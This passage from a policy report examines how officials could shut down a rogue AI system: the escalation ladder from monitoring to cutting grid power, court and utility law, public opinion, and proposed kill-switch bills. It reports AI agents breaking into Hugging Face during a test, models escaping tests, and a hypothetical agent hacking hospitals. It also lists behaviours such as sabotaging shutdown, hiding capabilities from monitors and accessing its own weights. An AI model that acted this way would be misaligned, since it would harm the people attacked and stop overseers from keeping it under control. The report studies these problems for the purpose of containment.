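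A developer that runs the system itself can obey an order almost immediately. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The company built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if Control Room itself goes down. OpenAI had needed two and a half hours in September, but it had this much better tool by November 2026, when *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's wider approach to containment and monitoring.

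The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to act, and Control Room covers OpenAI's research computers. It would have been the right tool for July's agents if anyone had known about them, but it would not reach a copy of a model that another company runs. Big commercial models run across data centres around the world, in systems designed to have no single point of failure, and as Stan notes, the developer may not control all of them. In June, Anthropic could obey the Commerce Department in roughly 90 minutes because it ran Fable itself and could switch it off for everyone.

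### The Brown University report

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, considers the case where the developer can't simply switch the system off. It arranges the possible responses as a ladder, with cutting the electricity at the top as the costliest and least precise.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
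|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Cut its network access and cancel its credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | It has access that no human knows about |
| 3 | Switch off the model | Developer | Copies run on other people's machines |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it; a court order takes time |
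| 5 | Force others to cut its network connections | Internet carriers and exchanges, the building's operator | There are many private parties to reach, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Cut the grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power, or computers abroad |

Officials would need the strongest measure only if the others had failed. The developer might be unwilling or unable to act, someone or something might have compromised its systems, or people might not agree quickly enough that control had been lost. These failures could easily happen together, because a capable system that resisted shutdown might help cause them.

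In the report's main scenario, a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the agent on leased machines in a colocation data centre, where many companies rent space and equipment. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. The licence lets the developer control what the firm builds and sells but gives the developer no way to turn the agent off, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

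Colgan and colleagues chose this middle range because legal obstacles matter there. They accept that people might quickly disregard those obstacles in a civilisational emergency, which is roughly what Posner and Vermeule say about every real crisis. In the middle range, a utility's lawyer who is asked at short notice to cut off a paying customer that has broken no rule of the electricity system will want to see a document that cites a statute.

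Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) concludes that if the country decided tomorrow to stop a rogue AI system by cutting its power, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Legislators and regulators did not write the power grid's rules for cases where an industrial customer must be disconnected urgently, or where events inside one building endanger people thousands of miles away. A utility can usually disconnect a customer at once if its wiring is dangerous, but in this case the wiring would be safe.

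Governors face a further problem when the harm and the machines are in different states. Suppose the hospitals are in Ohio and the leased machines are in Virginia. Ohio's governor may have an emergency but has no authority over a building in Virginia, and Virginia's governor, who does have that authority, may have no emergency. The federal government could act in both states, but a letter like the one that stopped Fable would achieve little, because the developer who received it would have nothing to switch off.

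The conclusion is a little too strong for the states. Florida's emergency statute lets the governor suspend electric power distribution, so if the machines and the harm were both in Florida, the governor could lawfully order the utility to cut power to the machines that night. It is unclear how many other states could do the same, and the answer probably matters more than any of the post-2020 limits.

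Even a lawful order to the utility to cut power might not stop the machines, because data centres routinely switch to backup generators. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. In 2024, about 60 data centres in northern Virginia left the grid on their own when a power line had a fault. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes a larger event of this kind in 2026, when data centres took 3 gigawatts of demand off PJM's system in seconds. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that the Energy Department counted on the same generators during July's heat wave. The generators would also keep a rogue agent running until someone ordered them off or the diesel ran out.

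Colgan and colleagues also caution that cutting the power is unlikely to work if a system can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can find it and issue an order. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host one are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect.

### How quickly courts can move

Colgan and colleagues think that if the companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is a court order, and they worry about how long that would take. The record is more encouraging than they suggest. A judge can grant a federal temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days and the judge can extend it once, so it can outlast a ten-day emergency order in Wyoming.

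The closest precedent is from 2010, when Microsoft wanted to disable Waledac, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, without knowing who ran it. Microsoft sued 27 unnamed defendants in a federal court in Virginia, and the judge ordered 277 internet domains cut off the same day. The court kept the case secret so that the operators would have no warning. Within three days, most of the infected computers had lost contact with the network. In February 2022, car-parts makers went to court in Ontario to stop lorry drivers from blocking the Ambassador Bridge. A judge granted an injunction the next day, and police had reopened the bridge two days after that, before Trudeau invoked the Emergencies Act.

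But Microsoft had spent months preparing its case, and the lorries on the bridge were in plain view. In the leased-hardware scenario, a judge might decide in an afternoon, but the lawyers might need two weeks to prepare, mostly to find out which building the order should name.

Judges can also move quickly against an order:

- On 28 January 2017, a federal judge in Brooklyn stopped deportations under President Trump's travel ban the day after he signed it.
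- In November 2021, an appeals court froze OSHA's vaccination-or-testing rule the day after the agency published it.
- In September 2023, Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham of New Mexico used a public health order to suspend the carrying of guns in Albuquerque, and a federal judge blocked the main part of it five days later. The county sheriff and the city's police chief had already refused to enforce it.

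An order to switch off an AI system could take effect within minutes or hours, while even the fastest judge would need about a day to rule on it. If the judge then lifted the order, the machines could come back on, so the government would want to use that day to collect evidence.

| Step | A fast case | A slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the incident | 12 minutes (OpenAI, September 2026) | 12 days (OpenAI, July 2026) |
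| Report it to the government | 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger (SB 53) | 15 days, or no duty at all (SB 53) |
| Agree that it is an emergency | 1 day (Philadelphia motorway, 2023) | No agreed threshold for AI |
| Find who controls the machines | Immediate if the developer runs them | Not known while July's attack lasted |
| Issue the order | Same day (PJM, July 2026) | Within a week (PJM, May 2026) |
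| Obtain compliance | 35 seconds after a decision (OpenAI's research systems); about 90 minutes (Anthropic) | No documented case for leased machines |
| Face a court | Blocked in 1 day (OSHA rule, 2021) | About a year (tariffs) |

The fast cases add up to roughly two days before the machines are shut off, and the slow ones to a month or more. The cases come from different events, so no actual incident would match either total, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

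### The post-2020 limits on the same clock

The post-2020 limits that cover every kind of emergency mostly restrict how long an order lasts rather than how soon it can begin. By the time they apply, an order to shut down machines will have either worked or failed for another reason.

Several rules apply before an order is signed, but most are narrow. Davis and colleagues describe a Utah law that requires the state health department to notify a legislative committee at least 24 hours before issuing an order that will last more than 30 days. That would be a serious delay in a fast incident, but the law covers only health orders, and an official could avoid the delay by issuing a 30-day order. In North Dakota, the state health officer can now issue a statewide order only if the governor has declared a statewide disaster or emergency, which adds one signature. North Carolina's governor needs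 the Council of State's consent for some of the strongest orders, and that rule covers all hazards, but it is older than the pandemic.

Kentucky's requirement that the attorney general approve any suspension of a statute could slow an order more. A governor who wanted a utility to cut off a customer might need to suspend the law that requires the utility to serve that customer. An attorney general from the other party could delay the suspension on the first night, perhaps for good legal reasons.

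The bans on particular orders apply immediately, and an official can't avoid them by waiting. A court would have to stretch even the bans that protect commerce to help the owner of a data centre that was ordered to shut down. As Davis and colleagues describe them, the laws in Idaho and Kansas protect people's freedom of movement for religious or commercial purposes, and cutting a data centre's power doesn't require anyone to stay at home.

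A limit on how long an emergency lasts can also block a new declaration if the danger returns, as could happen under the ARTICLE ONE Act. If Pennsylvania restored power on day 20 and the agent reappeared on day 25, the governor's lawyers would have to explain why this was a new emergency, while the company's lawyers would point out that it was the same agent. Ohio's 60-day bar on reissuing a cancelled order creates the same problem, but only for infectious disease.

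A court made the rule most likely to delay an agency in any kind of emergency. Since the *Palm* ruling, a Wisconsin agency has to go through rulemaking unless its order names a particular person or company, and the dissenting justices thought that even emergency rulemaking would take weeks. In the first days of an incident, when nobody knows which data centre to name, an official would be tempted to issue a broad order to all of them, which would require rulemaking.

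### Whether officials hesitate

A limit that takes effect on day 21 could still slow an official on day one if she expects to be sued or overruled by legislators and decides that the fight isn't worth it. Limited evidence suggests that this happens.

In November 2021 a Missouri state judge struck down the regulations under which local health officials had been issuing orders, and the attorney general then wrote to health departments telling them to stop enforcing their orders. Laclede County's health department announced that it would cease all COVID-19 work, including contact tracing and case investigations. The lawsuit had been about orders, which contact tracing does not require, so the department seems to have given up more than it lost in court.

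Other evidence is weaker. In Ripley County, Indiana, the change was among residents, who stopped reporting violations to a health officer whom the commissioners could overrule. Some officials told NPR in 2026 that they had become reluctant to use their remaining powers, but they blamed threats and harassment at least as much as the law. These causes would be very hard to separate, and no study appears to have measured whether officials now take longer to issue an emergency order than they did before 2020.

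However, governors, who have their own lawyers and a reason to look decisive, don't seem to have become timid. Michigan's health department replaced many of Governor Whitmer's restrictions within days of her defeat in the state supreme court. Lujan Grisham issued her gun order knowing that she would face a lawsuit. Shapiro declared a disaster within a day of a motorway collapse, although Pennsylvania had the tightest new time limit on emergencies of any large state.

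Commerce Secretary Lutnick did not hesitate in June, when he gave Anthropic an evening to comply on a legal theory that nobody had tried before. Local officials are more likely to hesitate. A Florida county emergency manager considering a seven-day order against a data centre would face a company with more lawyers than the county has, and she would have to rely on someone else's account of the danger.

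## Whether the public would accept drastic action against AI

When officials hesitate to issue an order, it is often because they expect people to resist it. The fourth premise of the argument about emergency powers implies that the public would resist an AI shutdown order as it came to resist pandemic orders. That comparison is shaky because Republicans turned against the pandemic restrictions but the public as a whole did not. A shutdown order could still fail because people ignored it despite thinking it lawful, or because, even if they welcomed it, no statute allowed it.

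### Lawful, accepted and obeyed

Legal authority, perceived legitimacy and compliance usually go together, so it takes an odd case to see the difference.

In January 1974, during the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon signed an emergency law that required states to adopt a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit or lose federal highway money. Congress had the power to do this, and for years polls found that most Americans supported the limit. But by the 1980s most drivers on rural interstates were breaking it. The law depended on a small sacrifice from millions of people every day, and the police could catch only a few of those who broke it. Congress repealed the limit in 1995.

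If the developer runs an AI model on its own machines, only one company has to obey a shutdown order. But many models have open weights, so anyone can download a copy and run it. An order to stop using one of these models would in effect apply to thousands of people, most of whom had seen no harm from it. Some of them would keep their copies running, even if the order were lawful and most of the country approved of it.

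By contrast, people in New Zealand stayed at home during the first nine days of lockdown, which the High Court later ruled unlawful. In polls in April 2020, more than eight in ten New Zealanders backed the government's response.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a rogue system shut down hospitals in several states, and the president ordered every large AI company to halt its models that evening. Most people would probably support the order. The companies would probably comply for the first few days, partly because refusing would look terrible. But an order that broad would be legally weak under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, and the ruling would come long after the companies had halted their models.

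Companies may also obey an order they consider wrong, as Anthropic did when it switched off Fable in June. Such compliance is weak evidence of what the public would accept.

### Whether broad agreement can stand in for law

Some legal scholars think an official can be right to break the law in an emergency. Richard Fallon, whose view Bradley discusses, would treat certain presidential acts in highly urgent cases as "lesser legal evils", which still break the law but are perhaps forgivable.

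Two law professors at Berkeley, Chachko and Linos (2024), in *Emergency Powers for Good*, go further and propose a test that courts could use to uphold some of these acts. They are interested in what they call transformative measures, which change policy lastingly instead of restoring things to how they were before the crisis. The traditional test asks whether a measure is necessary and proportionate, and a transformative measure fails it almost by definition. Chachko and Linos keep the traditional requirements of a severe crisis, an open procedure and a time limit, but replace proportionality with two new conditions:

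- Leaders across party lines and across political institutions must support the measure.
- The measure must not fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, even indirectly.

By their own account, the test is strict. Of their three American examples, only President Bush's 2008 rescue of the car makers passes, because the president-elect and the Democratic leaders of both chambers of Congress also supported it. President Trump's border wall and President Biden's student loan plan fail.

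Schmidt and Kimbrell, two staff members of the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which campaigns to limit emergency powers, object in *Unlawful Actions for Good* that a crisis produces artificial agreement. Frightened people support measures they would normally distrust, critics keep quiet for fear of seeming disloyal, and judges defer. The agreement then fades, but the measure stays in place. They also think the test is too vague to restrain anyone. The money to rescue the car makers came from a fund that Congress had created for financial institutions, the Senate had already rejected a separate bill for the car makers, and many Republicans opposed the idea. Schmidt and Kimbrell ask what wouldn't count as consensus if this did, and argue that the Constitution already provides a way to measure consensus, which is to pass a law.

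In their reply, *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos point out that Schmidt and Kimbrell ignored the second condition, which is meant to catch a consensus driven by fear. They add that time limits would still apply, and that they wrote the test for courts in stable democracies, where it would supplement existing constitutional limits.

Schmidt and Kimbrell have the stronger argument. A rule against burdening vulnerable groups does nothing to stop a frightened country from agreeing on a mistake that affects everyone equally or one unpopular company. A time limit is a better safeguard, but it fits awkwardly with measures meant to bring lasting change. But Schmidt and Kimbrell's preference for legislation has a weakness, because a minority can block a law that most of the Senate wants. The car makers' bill failed with 52 senators in favour and 35 against because it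 needed 60 votes to proceed.

The disagreement matters less for AI than it first appears. Switching off one dangerous system for two weeks is an ordinary emergency measure, and the old proportionality test works well for it. The dispute would become serious if a president used emergency powers to ban the training of any stronger model, with the support of both parties' leaders. Chachko and Linos's test would count that support in the ban's favour, while Schmidt and Kimbrell would tell the president to get a statute. With that much support he probably could, and legislatures can act quickly in an emergency, as Britain did when it passed its Coronavirus Act in six days.

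### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Pollsters often asked about AI after the July attack on Hugging Face. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) reports that in a Politico poll that September, six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity", and half wanted development paused. The same week, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

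The two results probably differ because respondents had different choices. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave adults four options for what AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Many people in the second group might well support a "pause" if they had no milder option.

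The other polls vary in quality. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) is among the best, with 2,140 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling, interviewed on 24–28 September. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) is an online survey of 1,976 adults, conducted on 25 February for a technology policy think tank. The AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter AI rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It used online panels that people sign up for themselves, a weaker method than random sampling.

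| Question | Pollster | Answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is AI developing in the US? | AP-NORC | Too quickly 64, about right 25, too slowly 8 |
| How important is it that the government keep AI under human control? | AP-NORC | Extremely or very important: about 80 |
| How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac University Poll | Very 38, somewhat 35 |
| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Quinnipiac University Poll | Support 86, oppose 9 |
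| Does the government do enough to regulate AI? | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Too little 68 |
| Should the most powerful AI systems have a guaranteed "off switch"? | AI Policy Institute | Agree 86, disagree 6 |
| Should the government use emergency laws to force AI companies to comply? | Morning Consult | Oppose 45, support 35, unsure 20 |

No national poll appears to have asked whether a governor or a president should be able to order an AI system switched off. The last two questions in the table come closest, and their results suggest opposite answers.

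In AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans agreed that "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." The statement doesn't specify who would hold the switch, what would justify using it or who would lose a service. A company that could turn off its own models would satisfy it. Respondents had also just read two statements about losing control of AI, and they saw no argument against the switch. When the same survey presented both sides' arguments about government safety testing, support was 59 percent. Testing is a different policy, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the 86 percent overall agreement on the off switch is probably close to the most support it would get.

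The question about emergency laws named a government power, and more people opposed using it than supported it. However, the Pentagon was then pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military uses, so "compliance" meant loosening restrictions on AI. Fifty-six percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Republicans supported using emergency laws by 54 percent to 29, and Democrats opposed it by 57 to 28. The parties might well switch positions under a Democratic president, or if the order were to shut something down.

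### From general worry to a particular order

Worrying about AI does not necessarily mean supporting a governor who has just shut off a service. Many people who worry about AI do not consider it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted for the magazine The Argument in late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The poll preceded the July attack, so the 6 percent figure may have risen since.

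Support for drastic measures also depends heavily on the alternative. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21. Similarly, 57 percent would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent would if the alternative came with safeguards.

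When an official orders a shutdown, the company will usually offer a patch, closer monitoring or an outside audit instead, much as Anthropic did to get its models back in June. Most people would probably prefer a supervised repair to a shutdown, at least until the repair failed.

Public acceptance may also depend on who gives the order. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28 percent of voters wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and only 11 percent the president. AP-NORC found that 31 percent of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, and that 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job. Two thirds of Americans told CBS News that government policy certainly or probably won't ensure that people use AI appropriately.

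The public doesn't trust AI companies much either. Seventy-four percent of adults told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In 2019, 58 percent of voters were more concerned about the government and 35 percent about tech companies, but Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that by June 2026 more voters feared the companies than the government. A developer that defied a shutdown order therefore couldn't count on much sympathy, and neither could the official who issued it. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most with decisions about AI, an independent scientific or ethics board came first, with just 22 percent.

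Worry could still turn into support quickly. Alsan and colleagues found during the pandemic that fear makes people more willing to give up rights, and an AI incident that disabled a hospital's computers would frighten people fast. The effect would probably fade with the danger, as it did then. Support may also depend on the kind of incident. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of adults were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents doing harm autonomously. The public may therefore accept an order against a criminal gang's model more readily than one against a model acting on its own, even if the second is more dangerous.

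### Lockdowns and shutdowns compared

Lockdowns made nearly everyone give up something, such as school, work, worship or seeing their parents. An order to shut down an AI product would burden one company and its users. About one in four Americans use chatbots daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026), and most of them could switch to a competitor within hours, as Fable's users presumably did in June. Regular use doesn't seem to make people much more favorable to the industry. Among heavy users, 63 percent told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government does too little to regulate AI, only five points below the public as a whole.

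The main reason to doubt the fourth premise is that a shutdown would face different opponents than lockdowns did. Millions of people resisted lockdowns by protesting, voting and quietly disobeying. A company with excellent lawyers would resist a shutdown, as would business customers such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order within two weeks. They would fight mostly in court and in Congress, where a small group that loses a lot often does better than a large group that gains a little.

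A shutdown may be harder to justify than a lockdown because the harm may be less visible. During the pandemic anyone could look up the day's deaths, and people still disagreed about the danger. In July, hundreds of agents attacked a company for days and the public noticed nothing. An order that worked perfectly would stop the harm before anyone saw it, leaving people with a broken service and, as in June, only an official's word that something worse had been about to happen. A governor who waited until surgeons were cancelling operations could justify the order more easily, but some of the harm would already have been done.

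The public would tolerate an AI shutdown most easily in its first weeks. Republicans turned against the pandemic closures only after months, whereas the June order ended within three weeks. Public support would be harder to keep if nobody could show that the system was safe to turn back on, because a shutdown with no end date is effectively a ban, and voters prefer safety standards to a ban by three to one.

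Experts would probably disagree more openly about AI than they did about COVID-19 in March 2020, when health officials in most rich countries recommended roughly the same things. The specialists who know an AI model best usually work for the company that built it. In June the administration and Anthropic gave opposite accounts of how dangerous Fable was, and most people had no way to tell who was right. An order backed by outside testers would be easier to accept, and that backing matters more because trust in both politicians and AI executives is low.

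An AI shutdown could become as unpopular as a lockdown, or more so, because people depend on AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans using AI daily at work rose from 15 to 23 percent between April and November 2025, and the models have improved a lot since then. The same people may want tougher rules. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (August 2026) found that 59 percent support strict regulation and that daily users also worry about AI. But people who want strict rules could still be furious if a shutdown stopped the payroll system.

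The CrowdStrike failure gives some idea of the disruption that drastic action against AI could cause. On 19 July 2024 the security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. People understood that it was an accident. If a governor had caused the same disruption on purpose, to stop a danger that most people hadn't seen, angry people would have had an obvious person to blame.

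Exemptions would help in some cases, as they did for essential businesses in the pandemic. Exempting a hospital from an order against the model itself is much harder, since the hospital's copy may be as dangerous as all the others. Cutting power to a shared data centre is even less selective. Suppose the agents attacking Ohio's hospitals run on leased machines in a building that also hosts a Virginia hospital's patient records. An official who cuts the power may save patients in Ohio but endanger patients in Virginia. The Virginia patients' families would know whom to blame, while the Ohio patients would not know that the shutdown had saved them.

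## Proposed AI shutdown powers and the limits written into them

An official who shut off an AI system today would have to rely on a law written for another purpose, such as controlling exports or responding to hurricanes, and explain to customers who objected why it applied. Lawmakers began drafting powers specifically for AI shutdowns in the second half of 2026. By early December, the American proposals were all still bills, drafts or recommendations. They differ considerably on what would justify a shutdown order and who would issue it. The AI Kill Switch Act has the most detailed rules for starting a shutdown but none for ending one.

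### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. Lieu argued that the country needed the bill to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The timing was partly luck, since the text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

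Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the homeland security secretary would make large AI companies maintain the ability to stop their own models, and could order them to use it. Each company would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. The secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would count:

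- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interferes with it.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escapes control, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

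Only the item on unintended conduct requires any harm. The one on escaping control is very broad. The bill gives examples, such as a system that disobeys its operator in critical infrastructure, changes its own safety restrictions or gets access to its own weights, but these illustrate the definition without limiting it. A shopping assistant that kept steering customers towards one brand against its instructions would arguably qualify. The secretary's order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so nobody should expect a national shutdown over a shopping assistant. Still, the proportionality rule is doing most of the work that the trigger ought to do. (The bill would at least set the threshold that Somani and colleagues had found missing, though a low one.)

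The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws, and the bill limits the term to tests in a controlled environment. It doesn't define "other structured testing". The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking test, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that no covered incident had occurred. The government would answer that breaking into another company's servers isn't part of a test, and it would probably win. But many of 2026's incidents began when models escaped from tests, and a company facing an order would try the argument.

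The secretary also couldn't issue an emergency order until an incident had happened. The bill tells the secretary to consider making companies prepare to respond to evidence of a credible risk with milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its customers to an earlier version.

#### Who decides and who must obey

The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, though neither could veto an order. The bill wouldn't require an emergency declaration, so a shutdown under it would fall outside the National Emergencies Act. The reforms in the ARTICLE ONE Act wouldn't apply either, because they depend on a declaration.

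A company would have to obey if it runs and offers to others an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product that incorporates one, and earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year.

The revenue condition fits new models poorly. If officials count revenue model by model, Anthropic's Fable would have been exempt when it was released in June 2026, because it had earned nothing in 2025. The research prototype involved in July's attack was not on sale. The secretary would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year, ideally starting with this gap. Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a mid-sized firm runs a hacking agent on leased machines. That firm would probably fall below the revenue line too, and the bill does not cover its landlord or the electricity company.

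A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The government would check compliance by audit or inspection. After a hearing, a company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That maximum is about two weeks' revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, and about three and a half hours' revenue for one with $50 billion.

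#### How an order would end

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill does not prevent that court from suspending an order while it hears the case, but it sets no deadline for the court. The same court ruled on the Campbell coal plant more than fifteen months after the government ordered the plant to stay open.

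The 48-hour and five-day deadlines in the proposed Kill Switch Act match those in federal aviation law. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends a pilot's or airline's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to challenge the finding of an emergency and gets a decision within five days. That challenge goes to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, and if the board finds no emergency, the suspension is put on hold until the appeal is over. Under the Kill Switch Act, the challenge would go to the secretary who gave the order.

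Congress would receive a report on the incident, the company and the measures ordered, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and requires no vote. A shutdown order would remain in force without renewal until the secretary withdrew it or a court struck it down. The bill has no standard for deciding when a system is safe to turn back on.

The bill doesn't require drills, and the shutdown standards the secretary would publish within 180 days would be voluntary. The omission of drills is strange because a switch may fail when someone needs it, as OpenAI's automatic stop did in September. Since 1992, federal workplace safety rules have required plants that handle large amounts of hazardous chemicals to inspect and test their emergency shutdown systems. The same rule could be written for AI in a sentence or two.

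### California's recommendations

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly. On 18 September 2026 he revived the idea of a shutdown requirement amid alarm over rogue AI incidents (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cites attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents that worked together to defeat security protocols.

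The order led to a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state's Government Operations Agency released on 18 November after consulting the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that companies be required to write containment protocols for shutting down their models, that outsiders verify these protocols, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A shutdown order would take effect at once and stay in force while a court reviewed it. This goes further than SB 1047, which required companies to have an off switch but did not let an official order them to use it.

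The report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This cap would be a standing rule for the industry and would need a different justification from an order against one system that has already escaped human control.

A California shutdown power would reach more developers than any other state's, since 32 of the 50 leading private AI companies are based there, by the executive order's count. Its weak point is the word "emergency". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers published five days after the report, objects that an emergency is a matter of judgement and that nobody has specified what evidence would prove one. California's legislature can already end a declared state of emergency by concurrent resolution, but that check would apply to a shutdown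 order only if the new law linked the two.

None of this is law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature on the recommendations starting then.

### Powers to block a release

Three other federal proposals would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares them as they stood on 4 December.

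The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and the least prescriptive. Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it in July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the original co-sponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the July version would have set uniform national rules on audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for bigger developers. Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined, adds an Office of AI Security and civil penalties connected with near misses, but contains no binding federal safety standards.

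Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would reduce the need for emergency orders to stop releases. But the requirement would not address a model that misbehaves inside its developer's laboratory before the developer has applied for approval, which is roughly what happened in July.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced its outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. The act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally, and would let the commerce secretary halt a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce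 Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models become more capable. According to Hashim and colleagues, the power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a power to block models and to override state AI laws. By December, however, none of the three Commerce Department bills would override stronger state laws. That would leave room for a California shutdown power, but the state and federal governments could then give the same company different orders.

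Anthropic, which received the June directive on Fable, has circulated its own draft bill. Politico obtained it in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk.

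*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim 2026), a newsletter article, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That seems right for the June order, because on the public evidence the commerce secretary could hardly have shown an imminent billion-dollar risk. Whether this counts against the draft depends on whether the June order was justified, and Anthropic, which wrote the draft, has an obvious interest in the answer.

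| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What would justify an order | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | An incident that has already occurred | Homeland security secretary |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Serious and immediate danger | Commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Release without approval | Commerce Department regulator |
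| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed, without its original Republican lead | A dangerous model | Commerce Department regulator |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or badly hurt | Commerce Department |
| California's report | Recommendation to legislators | An emergency | The state |

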